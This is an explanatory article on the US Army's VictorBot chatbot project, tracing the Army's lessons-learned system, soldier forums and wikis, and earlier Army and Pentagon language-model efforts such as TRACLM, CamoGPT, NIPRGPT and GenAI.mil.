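# VictorBot, the US Army's chatbot for soldiers

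## How the Army passed on lessons before chatbots

VictorBot is a chatbot that the United States Army is building to answer soldiers' questions using its official manuals and lessons reported by other units. It is part of Victor, a platform that combines the chatbot with a discussion forum. Combined Arms Command manages the project. This organization at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, oversees Army doctrine, training and leader education. A prototype became publicly known in April 2026. In August, a first group of soldiers and civilian staff began testing the application, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026).

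Long before VictorBot, the Army needed a way to pass on what one unit had learned from its mistakes, in training or in combat, before other units repeated them. It set up a center for this purpose in 1985. Soldiers later had a shared database and, for a time, websites that they largely ran for each other. VictorBot will draw on much of the same material, so the weaknesses of these older systems help show what a chatbot could fix.

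### From an observation to a published lesson

Doctrine is the Army's official published guidance on how it fights and operates, much of it in field manuals. In everyday use, a lesson learned is an observation from training or combat that someone has recorded so that other units can act on it. Many of these observations first come up in an after action review (AAR), a structured discussion in which a unit goes over what it planned, what happened and what it should change. The after-action report, also abbreviated AAR, is a written document for people outside the unit.

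The U.S. Army's *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) sets the rules for passing on lessons. Suppose a division returns from an exercise in which the opposing side located its command post by its radio signals, and a sergeant who was there writes this down. Under the regulation, the note is an observation, meaning comments on an event from someone who saw or experienced it. The division's lesson manager, whom the commander appoints to run the local program, works out with the staff whether the division can handle the matter itself or should send it up. Observations sent up go into the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, a database that all the services share. The division should also submit a full after-action report within 90 days.

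The next step is validation, a check that the observation is accurate, relevant and likely to help somebody do better. The regulation made the Combined Arms Center responsible for the procedures. (The center became Combined Arms Command in October 2025, according to Woode (2025), *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command*.) The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which came under it, was responsible for overseeing the program. A validated observation becomes a lesson, which is either a best practice to copy or an issue to fix. Three or more validated observations from different sources within a reasonable period make a trend.

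The Center could then publish the lesson in a handbook or bulletin, written with the part of the Army responsible for the subject. Published material must protect the identity and performance of the people and units involved. If the problem calls for new equipment, a different organization or rewritten doctrine, it goes to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, where a working group of staff officers, a council of colonels and a committee of generals can take it up. The regulation's definition of "lessons learned" applies only once the Army has changed how it does something.

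These distinctions matter to anyone searching the archive. Units enter observations into the database to be validated, so an unchecked note can sit beside a lesson that several units have confirmed. A reader or program that treats the two alike will give a sergeant's first impression as much weight as an established practice.

The archive is also limited by what gets reported, which better searching cannot fix. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2016) announced that the Army was reinforcing the duty of units to write and submit after-action reports. Two years later, however, a directive on readiness freed commanders of brigades and smaller units from the requirement to take part in the lessons process. These include the battalions, companies and platoons that do most of the close fighting. Army headquarters can still order a report on a particular deployment or exercise, and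 the Center could send out collection teams. Otherwise, a company's experience enters the system only if somebody in the company, or above it, chooses to write it up.

### The Center for Army Lessons Learned

The Center grew partly out of the invasion of Grenada in 1983. After it, Gen. John A. Wickham Jr., then the Army's chief of staff, wanted an organization to collect lessons from training and combat and share them across the force. He gave the question to Col. Wesley Clark, who delivered a draft regulation and a proposal for what became the Center in June 1984. It opened at Fort Leavenworth on August 1, 1985, according to the U.S. Army's *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 30 years of service* (2015). The Army had also spent heavily on the National Training Center, its exercise ground in the Mojave Desert, but the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *History of the Army's Lessons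 Learned System* records that there was no method for capturing what units learned there.

At first, the Center focused mostly on the desert exercises. Its staff first collected lessons in a combat zone in 1989, in Panama, and later worked in Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan, among other places. The Center had a public website in 1994, early for an Army organization, according to the U.S. Army's *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 25 years*. It had analysts at Fort Leavenworth and also placed liaison officers in major headquarters overseas, who reported what they saw so that the Center could inform units preparing to deploy.

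The Center for Army Lessons Learned listed 17 publications dated January to June 2026 on its web page, including a study of Hamas tactics in Gaza, a guide to using small drones in company-level maneuver and a paper on supplying energy to the front in Ukraine. The same page also listed handbooks on shower and laundry operations and on the first hundred days of leading a platoon. By mid-2026 the Center also offered Quick-Fire, a dashboard that combined observations, uploaded documents, doctrine and training tasks, and tracked each observation from its arrival to the finished lesson.

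The Army's favorite example of the process working is the MRAP, a heavily armored truck that it sent to Afghanistan to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. Soldiers were dying in rollovers because the truck was top-heavy, the terrain was rough and the drivers were new to it. The Center brought together the organizations and experts who could help. The Army then sent trucks to its training centers, laid out courses that imitated Afghan terrain, restricted driving to trained soldiers, built rollover simulators and issued handbooks. The Army says rollover casualties fell, but it gave no figure. Of these measures, a search tool could have delivered only the handbooks.

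In July 2026, *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026) reported that the Army had recently inactivated the Center and moved many of its people and functions into a new directorate of Combined Arms Command. The stated reason was a realignment of the command, and Woode did not connect it with Victor. Paul Reese, the directorate's acting director, argued that having observation, change and assessment in one organization would let the Army check whether a fix had closed the gap. Auditors had been asking for a similar check since the early 1990s.

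### Whether anyone found the lessons

The Army had more trouble getting units to use lessons than writing them down. Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviewed the Army's lessons program in 1993, and its report *Army Training* found that units were repeating many of the same mistakes in exercises at the combat training centers. The program had no procedure for ranking lessons by importance or tracking what happened to them, and nobody held the Army's schools accountable for fixing the problems sent to them.

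Two years later GAO's *Military Training* (1995) compared all the services, and its worst figures came from outside the Army. One major Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database but received only about one request a week from its units in 1994. Marine Corps officials estimated that they had received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. Several Marines knew of nobody in their unit who had used the lessons database, and the reason was a lack of training. Navy staff complained of too much unranked material and too little time. GAO quoted an Air Force report on operations in Somalia that described the result: "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results."

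The Army did best in GAO's audit and was the only service whose analysts, a staff of about 25 at the Center, routinely looked for trends. They studied friendly fire incidents at the National Training Center from 1990 to 1993, the Army drew up a plan to reduce them, and GAO reported a fall of more than half. A before-and-after count at one site cannot separate the plan's effect from that of other changes in those years, but the MRAP story has no comparable figure. GAO also found that many faults the Center had reported in 1992, including badly coordinated fire and poorly planned communications, continued in 1995. The Army was repeating these mistakes despite having the best analysis and distributing its lessons widely, which suggests that access to the lessons was only part of the problem.

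The Joint Lessons Learned Information System dates from 2006, and the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, runs it. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined how military commands shared lessons about using contractors in operations, a subject abbreviated as OCS. At a demonstration in July 2014, the system let users search for only a single word, so it rejected "operational contract support". A search for "OCS" returned 2,191 results, some of them about officer candidate school, with no label that users could filter by. Joint Staff officials told GAO that regular users, such as the people who write doctrine, knew how to find what they needed, but occasional users found it hard.

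So people bypassed the shared system. Officials at U.S. Central Command said they shared these lessons entirely through personal relationships, emails and telephone calls. Other headquarters kept them on local sites behind firewalls. Pacific Air Forces' own site was not available to users at all in July 2014. An official at European Command said its internal process could take a year or more before a lesson went into the shared system. The Army again did better than the other services. It built a portal for contract-support lessons after finding them scattered across several repositories.

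GAO later recorded that the Joint Staff had addressed the specific complaint by creating a dedicated area for contract-support lessons in late 2015 and a standard title format so that users could search for them. The audit covered one logistical topic, and the search tool the auditors saw is now more than twelve years out of date. GAO counted reports, requests and search results in these studies, so its figures don't show how often a soldier with a question got an answer. A program that takes a question in ordinary English and looks for passages on the same subject is obviously useful when a lesson is lost among 2,191 search results, but much less useful when the lesson never arrived or when everybody had read it and nobody acted on it.

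### CompanyCommand

In 2000, a group of captains founded their own website, companycommand.com, for officers who were commanding a company, had commanded one or were about to. A company usually has 100 to 200 soldiers, and for many officers it is the first command that is fully theirs. *CompanyCommand*, a retrospective from the Association of the United States Army, compares the site to an officers' club, where members could swap documents, argue over problems and support each other. A sister site for platoon leaders soon followed. In late 2001, the association's president, retired general Gordon R. Sullivan, offered his help.

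An officer writing in Small Wars Journal, an online magazine on military affairs, valued the forum as a place to get help from peers with comparable experience, limited only by how many were willing to take part. In the official system, an observation went up, someone checked it, and a finished product came back down. On the forum, a captain could ask other captains a question and then ask a follow-up, which isn't possible with a handbook. The only check on the answers was members correcting each other.

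Keeping the site going also took a lot of unglamorous work. Tony Burgess, one of the founders, studied the site's volunteers and identified five roles they played, the first of which was contributing to the discussion themselves. In an article from NASA (2013), one volunteer described rearranging the topics in the section on soldiers and families so people could find things.

The Army took up the idea. By February 2008 it was running a series of forums inside its password-protected intranet, each with its own subject, and Col. James Galvin, who directed the effort, described them to reporters as a place for candid conversation among soldiers with similar jobs. DVIDS's *Soldiers’ Online Chats Produce Valuable Army Knowledge, Colonel Says* (2008) gives the official hope, which was to turn the talk into knowledge for the whole service. Ackerly (2012), in *Army Professional Forums reach 250,000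 members*, reported that the forums had passed that mark by January 2012. The new member was a staff sergeant who taught soldiers to counter roadside bombs and wanted his unit to keep up with current trends and equipment. (Ackerly dates the beginning to 2004 and four officers. The association's date of 2000 is the better one for CompanyCommand itself, since Sullivan was already offering support in 2001.)

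The figure of 250,000 members covers every forum the Army ran. CompanyCommand and the platoon leaders' site together had more than 20,000 members around the time the total passed 200,000. Membership figures also don't show how many people read or posted anything, or whether their units did better as a result. The Army knew it needed a better measure. Cianciolo, Heiden and Prevou (2006) had worked on metrics for the forums' effectiveness and impact for the Army's research institute, in *Assessing Army Professional Forums*.

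The lack of a convincing measure became dangerous when money got short. On May 28, 2009, Burgess emailed CompanyCommand's members to ask for help, and Small Wars Journal republished the message. He wrote that budgets and staff were facing cuts and that one colonel planned to meet his share by getting rid of the forum team. The forums as a whole survived that round and kept growing for at least two and a half years. It is harder to establish when and why CompanyCommand later faded, but the budget fight is at most part of the reason. The Army's decision to build a new discussion forum into Victor suggests that by 2026 its existing ones were no longer meeting the need.

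### The manuals that anyone could edit

In the summer of 2009 the Army tried letting soldiers edit its doctrine. Staff at Fort Leavenworth put seven field manuals on a wiki, a website whose readers can change the pages. Officials contrasted this with the three to five years it typically took to review and update a manual, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces test of wikis to revise TTPs* (2009). (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures, the practical part of doctrine.) Clint Ancker, who directed the Army's doctrine office, told the Lawrence Journal-World that commanders had been complaining that the Army was not keeping up with events in the field (*Wiki site helps Army update field manuals*).

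The choice of manuals fits that complaint. Small Wars Journal's *Want to Change Army Doctrine?* (2009) lists manuals on drone operations, searching captured sites and advising foreign forces, all common tasks in Iraq and Afghanistan. The wiki used the same software as Wikipedia, and anyone with an account on the Army's intranet could submit changes. The Bulletin's *Army opens a wiki to update field manuals* (2009) reported that everyone from privates to generals was invited to take part. The trial was to last 90 days. The Army then planned to assess it, make adjustments and begin converting more than 200 manuals, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center tests wikis to update tactics, techniques and procedures*.

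It is unclear how much power this gave a private. The Bulletin described soldiers rewriting the manuals, while the Lawrence paper and the Army's plan for the later conversions described soldiers commenting on them. The difference matters because doctrine carries the Army's authority. Letting any edit take effect at once would keep a manual current but leave its changes unapproved, while making every edit wait for the doctrine office's approval would bring back the old bottleneck, possibly with a longer queue.

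It is unclear how many soldiers took part in the wiki or why the idea went no further, since the coverage from that summer is about the launch. In August 2026, Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the Victor project, described how soldiers had carried the Army's knowledge, first in printed books, then as PDFs and eventually as audiobooks. He did not mention wikis, which is weak evidence that the wiki never replaced the ordinary manual.

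Soldiers already had many places to look for lessons when the Army's university press released an app in May 2026 with more than 1,200 articles from its professional journals. Brushwood (2026) reports in *New Line of Departure app puts lessons learned, tactical insights* that the website behind the app had over 50,000 views in April. The Army argues that soldiers lose time searching several systems, and that Victor should connect those systems and return one answer.

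### Language models and their vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. It does this by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, given the words so far. Modern chatbots have a language model at their core.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of material, such as Army manuals. This adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its output. When a manual changes, the developers may have to train the model again.

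Retrieval means finding relevant passages in a collection of documents and giving them to the model with the user's question. Retrieval doesn't change the model. If someone replaces an old manual in the collection with a new one, the next search can find the new text.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong radio setting or a paragraph number that does not exist in a real manual. The model writes its errors as fluently as everything else, so the wording of an answer gives the reader little warning.

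## The Army's own language models from 2023

Before Victor became public, different Army offices had tried both fine-tuning and retrieval. Sgt. Star, a much simpler chatbot, answered potential recruits' questions on the Army's recruiting website years before ChatGPT.

### TRACLM

In October 2022, analysts at The Research and Analysis Center, part of Army Futures Command, were supporting Project Convergence, a large experiment in which the Army tests whether equipment still in development works together. They used an early language model called T0 to sort and summarize documents on classified networks. T0 handled many of the documents well but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and the analysts could not have used a commercial service on a classified network.

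*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the center's researchers responded. They took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and fine-tuned them on Army publications, producing three versions of a model they called TRACLM. Training a model from scratch would have cost far too much, and running one on the Army's own computers meant that classified material could not leak to a company.

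The researchers wrote scripts to download unclassified publications from the Army's public website in March 2023 and again in April 2024. The final collection had 4,329 documents and about 82 million tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Regulations made up 20 percent of the text and field manuals 7 percent. General orders made up two thirds of the documents but only a tenth of the text, because they are short. None of the main categories was a collection of lessons from units, so TRACLM could learn official procedures but not recent lessons from units.

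The first version started from RedPajama-INCITE, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Ruiz and Sell assumed that it could handle nearly raw manuals, so they only converted the text to lower case and removed extra spaces. After 18 hours of training, the model could continue a passage of Army prose but could not reliably follow an instruction.

For the second version, they switched to Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and cut the tables of contents, references and acknowledgments from the manuals. They also added a second round of training on about 52,000 general questions and answers, none specific to the Army. This taught the model to respond like a chatbot, but it had trouble with follow-up questions.

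The third version started from Mistral 7B, and this time the researchers had a larger model, Mixtral, write questions and answers from chunks of the manuals. They prompted a model to grade each pair. If a pair fell short, the program tried again, up to ten times, and the researchers dropped any chunk that never produced a usable pair. This produced about 500,000 Army examples, which they mixed with 300,000 general ones. Training took 26 hours on a single workstation, or about three days including the time spent generating the questions. A large part of the method's appeal was that a small research office had the resources to use it.

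### How well TRACLM did

At first the researchers judged each version by reading its answers to a fixed set of prompts. They then built MilBench, a set of automated tests. One test has 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at the U.S. Military Academy and the Army's staff college for mid-career officers. The staff college questions came from online study guides with outdated exam questions. Four others have 10,000 items each and test how well a model handles military text. In one, the model chooses a missing word, and in another it decides whether one sentence really follows another. MilBench also includes two standard public tests, MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for resistance to common misconceptions.

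TRACLM's score on the exam questions rose with each version, from 31 percent to 58 and then 70. But the researchers changed the starting model each time, so the gains come partly from better models by Meta and Mistral. The comparison with other models in the table is more useful. All scores are percentages.

| Test | TRACLM, version 3 | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
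|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army exam questions | 69.9 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Missing word | 78.2 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Next sentence | 85.6 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| Paraphrase | 65.7 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 43.8 |
| Same meaning | 73.3 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 73.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.3 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 50.3 | 48.5 | 36.4 | 71.6 |
| Average | 69.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 66.0 |

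Mistral 7B Instruct is the fairest comparison for TRACLM because Mistral made this general-purpose chatbot from the same starting model. TRACLM scored nine points higher on the exam questions, a difference of about 50 questions, so fine-tuning did seem to add Army knowledge to the model.

TRACLM also had the highest average, but only because of the next-sentence test, a yes-or-no task on which Llama 3 and Mixtral did little better than chance. Without that test, Mixtral's average would be slightly higher than TRACLM's. Ruiz and Sell say that their tasks derive partly from doctrine, which was also TRACLM's training text, so some of the test sentences may have been in its training data. On the exam questions, which are closest to what a soldier might ask, Llama 3 and Mixtral both scored higher than TRACLM, though by margins too small to mean much. Llama 3 was about the same size as TRACLM and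 had no special Army training. The published comparison includes no commercial model, and the researchers worried that questions sent to a company's servers could end up in its training data.

The paper also shows two conversations side by side, one with TRACLM and one with a general model called Zephyr. When asked for the eight principles of sustainment (the Army's word for supply and support), Zephyr gave a generic list that began with planning and organization. TRACLM's list was much closer to doctrine. Ruiz and Sell, who built TRACLM, credit it with perfect recall, but it named "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". The next question mentioned Class III and Class V supplies. TRACLM correctly explained these as fuel and ammunition, while Zephyr explained them as consumables and repair parts.

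TRACLM could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 words, and its answers contained more fabrications as a conversation approached that limit. It sometimes generated text identifying OpenAI as its creator, an error that came from the general examples in its training data. Ruiz and Sell told researchers to check all its output and urged "extreme caution" before anyone built it into an Army system.

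### Fine-tuning against newer models

TRACLM is now a historical example because much stronger general models have come out since 2024. Later studies of whether military fine-tuning is still worthwhile have had mixed results.

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells AI systems to run on soldiers' own devices, reported the most favorable result. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best models available, on questions about infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at low, medium and high reasoning effort, making 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner's model won three, lost two and tied seven.

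A tie here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. The cyber test had 142 questions, and at medium effort EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, which still counted as a tie. The result on general military knowledge is more solid because that test had 5,000 questions. EdgeRunner's model made about 5 percent fewer errors on it than GPT-5 at medium effort. The company wrote the tests and has not published them, citing national security, though it offers U.S. service members and civil servants an audit. Its strongest argument may be that the model runs on a good laptop, so a soldier could still use it after the enemy had cut the network.

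*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), from Korea University and its partners, reported a less favorable result for fine-tuning. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on more than 8,000 U.S. defense publications, then on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and defense news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score on the team's multiple-choice test rose from 72 to 86 percent. A general model almost four times its size scored 78 percent, but GPT-5 scored 92 percent with no military fine-tuning and also beat the fine-tuned model on questions that required a written answer.

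GPT-5 may have had some help in that test, because the researchers used it to throw out questions with doubtful answers. A question on which GPT-5 disagreed with the answer key was therefore less likely to survive. On the other hand, GPT-5 was already more than a year old when the study came out. (Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, provided 96 percent of the funding, and three of its employees are among the authors.)

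Park and colleagues also tested the training stages separately. Training on the publications alone brought the model to 79 percent, training on questions and answers alone brought it to 80, and the two together brought it to 85. This helps explain the history of TRACLM, whose researchers had found something similar by trial and error when they moved from raw manuals to half a million questions.

General models also did well in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models know military rules, such as when a soldier may open fire. The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored above 93 percent in most categories without special training. Weaker models, mostly small ones, scored 69 to 84 percent. Even the best models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

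So fine-tuning still makes sense for a small model that has to work without a connection, but the case for it is weaker when soldiers can reach a large model over a network. The main results of these studies don't compare a fine-tuned model with a general one that can look things up in the manuals, which is the comparison that matters most for a system like Victor. Ruiz and Sell included retrieval tests in their plans for MilBench.

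### CamoGPT

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built a chatbot, CamoGPT, around existing models while another Army office was training its own model. The center began work in the fall of 2023 and first deployed CamoGPT in the spring of 2024, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*, though WIRED dates the first prototype to June 2024. The team had three service members, four contract developers and a contract technical lead. CamoGPT worked on the military's unclassified and classified networks but could not search the internet.

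In early 2025 CamoGPT ran on Meta's Llama 3.3, which Eric Schmitz, who led the center's operations and intelligence portfolio, called "expendable" if a better model came out. The team did no training of its own, but Capt. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, wanted an Army-specific model because it would be better at recognizing acronyms and basing its recommendations on doctrine. Another Army office had described such a model ten months before Comanse's article appeared, but Doyle's team was still hosting models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

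CamoGPT used retrieval to answer questions about Army documents. Users uploaded a document or a collection, and the answers drew on passages from it. Doyle advised people to make their questions as specific as possible to the concepts in the documents. According to Tradewinds, a site that lists AI products for the Defense Department, users could also share a set of files and prompts with colleagues and ask questions about a spreadsheet in plain English. Someone preparing a course could therefore build a small library on the subject and let the other instructors search it.

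Soldiers and civilian staff used CamoGPT to write training materials and translate documents, among other things. Comanse put the number of users at 75,000 in August 2025. Earlier that year, Doyle had counted about 4,000 daily users, which is probably a better guide to how many people relied on it.

The Army also used CamoGPT to look for material to remove. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to end policies that promoted what the order called divisive theories about race and gender. An internal memo then showed that officials at Training and Doctrine Command, which was responsible for the Army's training and guidelines, were using CamoGPT to review policies, programs and publications for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. A spokesman for the command confirmed this to WIRED but would not give details, according to *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’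 to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

Retrieval is not an obvious choice for this job because it picks out the passages that best match a question, while a review of this kind needs to find every relevant passage. Doyle told WIRED that "we're competing with 'control+F' in Adobe Acrobat," the ordinary search command. That command finds every use of a word but misses passages that make the same point in different words. A language model can recognize such a passage if the retrieval step finds it first. It is hard to know whether CamoGPT did the job better than a keyword search without figures on how much it missed or wrongly flagged. Any passage the Army has taken out is also unavailable to later chatbots that answer from Army publications.

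CamoGPT was still running in January 2026, and the Army had no plans to switch it off, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). By then it was a research platform again, where the Army tested AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) before moving them into regular use. A spokesperson explained that CamoGPT had caught on when the Army had no service-wide AI platform, but the Army had since bought one.

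### NIPRGPT and the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace

The Air Force had its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* described it as a tool for writing letters, background papers and computer code. It opened in June 2024, and more than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried it in the first three months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported that 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it before it closed.

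The Army blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said it had been great for training but its security "wasn't where we felt comfortable," especially with personal information and sensitive contract data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its website for commercial AI models.

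NIPRGPT's users had little time to save their work. Their chat histories would disappear, and their uploaded files would not move to the new site automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Air Force gave them no tool for exporting either. Losing this material is an annoyance with a chatbot that mostly drafts memos, but it would matter more for Victor, whose forum is supposed to collect what soldiers know.

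The Army's replacement was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which opened in May 2025. The company Ask Sage supplies it under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. Users can choose among models from several companies, and Ask Sage says its software also uses these models to check each other's answers. The first 30 days were free, after which units had to pay. About 19,000 people signed up in less than 45 days, and the Pentagon's AI office soon paid Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the service to military headquarters around the world, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

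The Workspace wrote the announcement of its own launch. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) quotes an official as saying that the Army had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week with the new tool. Three months later, Garciga described what seems to be the same job to SIGNAL Media, which covers military technology, but gave the number as 30,000. SIGNAL Media's *Army’s New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025) reports that three people did the job in under two weeks, instead of 45 people in 30 days. It isn't clear whether 300,000 or 30,000 is right, or who made the mistake. The announcement also lists a model called "LLM3A.3.3", apparently a garbled Llama 3.3.

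Even by the smaller figure, the Workspace saved a good deal of clerical work. Garciga also said that officials now needed an average of 35 days to triage a new regulation, down from as many as 120. Both tasks involve a lot of repetitive text, and the officials in charge should know what a correct result looks like. These figures are weaker evidence of how well the tool would answer a lieutenant's question about tactics.

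Garciga wanted the Army to buy commercial products for back-office jobs and stop what he called "science project" efforts to copy them, but he often stressed that military functions such as targeting and battle planning were different. The Army Research Laboratory, for instance, has continued to develop COA-GPT, an experimental battle-planning system in which leaders can show their intentions by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A system that answers soldiers' questions from doctrine falls somewhere between back-office and military work, since it searches documents as an office tool does but a unit may act on the answer in combat.

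The Workspace offered more than 23 models in January 2026. Its supplier had agreed in November 2025 to sell itself to BigBear.ai, another defense contractor, for $250 million, and a month later the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which does much of the same work at no charge to users. The Army was still keeping the Workspace open in February 2026, according to Koppelman and Spendley, in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* (Their publisher's investment affiliate was betting that BigBear.ai's share price would fall.)

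### AI at the Army's doctrine office

The people who write the Army's manuals were also learning to use AI. They work for the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, part of the same command that manages Victor. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the directorate had given everyone basic training and planned to have one expert in each division, called a "master gunner" after the Army's term for a unit's gunnery expert. The directorate was also adding AI to its course for new doctrine writers.

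AI gave the Army's doctrine writers modest help. One tool searched hundreds of texts for historical examples to illustrate a point, a task that could once take days. The writers also used AI to check grammar and get past writer's block. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan recalled giving a model some early ideas and getting back three paragraphs, from which the writers kept one sentence. He thought that sentence was very useful, and expected AI to help new doctrine arrive sooner, even if it only saved time "at the margins."

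McMahan told a military news site that he could give a model 10, 20 or 30 reports from exercises, ask what they had in common and then have it search the manuals for ideas that fit the pattern. He then had experts check the results. The Army's lessons analysts used to do a similar search for trends by hand. According to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, the writers started with CamoGPT because no other tool could handle sensitive unclassified material, and later moved to the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

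The most common hallucination they saw was an invented source. McMahan's example was a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in Military Review, an Army journal, that did not exist. A mistake like this is fairly easy to catch, because anyone can look for the article. In a more worrying case, a model based a question for a doctrine test on a real but outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject well. A soldier who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject doesn't have that knowledge.

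Richard Creed, the directorate's head, said that people would review every line a model produced. This review matters more once chatbots answer from the manuals. If an invented example got into a manual, a chatbot could repeat it to soldiers and correctly cite the manual as its source, so checking the citation would not reveal the error.

The directorate was also working with Combined Arms Command and industry partners on an AI tool made for doctrine writers. Creed's office expected it to help most at the Army's specialist schools, where writers have less time and fewer colleagues. Stenson did not name the tool or the companies. Combined Arms Command also manages Victor, but Victor is intended for soldiers who need to apply doctrine.

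## Commercial models at the Pentagon and the case for building

When the Army's plans for Victor became public in April 2026, its soldiers and civilian staff had been able to use a commercial chatbot at work for four months, free of charge, through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. A separate Army chatbot makes sense only if it can do something the models on that site cannot, or can do the same work more safely or cheaply.

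### GenAI.mil and its models

The site opened on December 9, 2025, with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Defense Department, which has called itself the War Department since a presidential order that year, offered free training with it (War Department, 2025). More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them in an email that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day," according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

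Staff may use the site for controlled unclassified information, which needs safeguards but is not classified. The Pentagon's security rating for cloud services of this kind is Impact Level 5. Staff cannot enter classified reports, even those with useful lessons. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research, told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon would also put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

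From the start, Gemini could search the web and use retrieval. The War Department said this would "ensure outputs are reliable," which is too strong. A model can still misread the right passage, and the search may return the wrong one.

In March 2026 Google added a tool that let staff build their own AI agents for unclassified work, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). By late April they had built 100,000 agents. OpenAI said ChatGPT would follow in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on August 31 as ChatGPT Mil, the same day as Grok for Government from Starshield AI.

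ChatGPT Mil lets users chat, upload files, organize their work into projects and build custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents. The Pentagon intends it for unclassified work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy and logistics. A defense official recommended Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Grok's features include "reusable playbooks" for preserving what an institution knows, a purpose close to Victor's.

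The reported usage figures are large but inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June. In September, Mazol said 1.7 million people had used the site and about half a million did so nearly every day. The June figure was probably a count of everyone who had ever used the site. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had given nearly the same one in early July.

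Mazol compared the 1.7 million with the roughly 80,000 people who were using generative AI at the department when the second Trump administration took office. The comparison overstates GenAI.mil's contribution, because much of the growth came earlier. The Air Force's NIPRGPT had reached 700,000 people before it closed.

### What the commercial site leaves to its users

Suppose a lieutenant wants to know how other units have hidden their command posts from an enemy who can detect radio signals. On GenAI.mil, the lieutenant can ask Gemini, which can find the doctrine that the Army publishes on the open web. But the lieutenant would have to find and upload any useful reports from the military's lessons database, and finding them is the hard part. Victor is supposed to have the material already, and its forum would also let the lieutenant ask someone who has done the job.

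The Army could get part of what VictorBot offers without a new platform. An office at Fort Leavenworth could load manuals and lessons into an agent or a custom GPT on GenAI.mil and keep them up to date. If this were left to individual users, they would build many such tools, some with old editions of the manuals, and a soldier would have no easy way to tell which one to trust. That is a good argument for one well-kept collection with somebody responsible for it, but a much weaker argument for a separate model.

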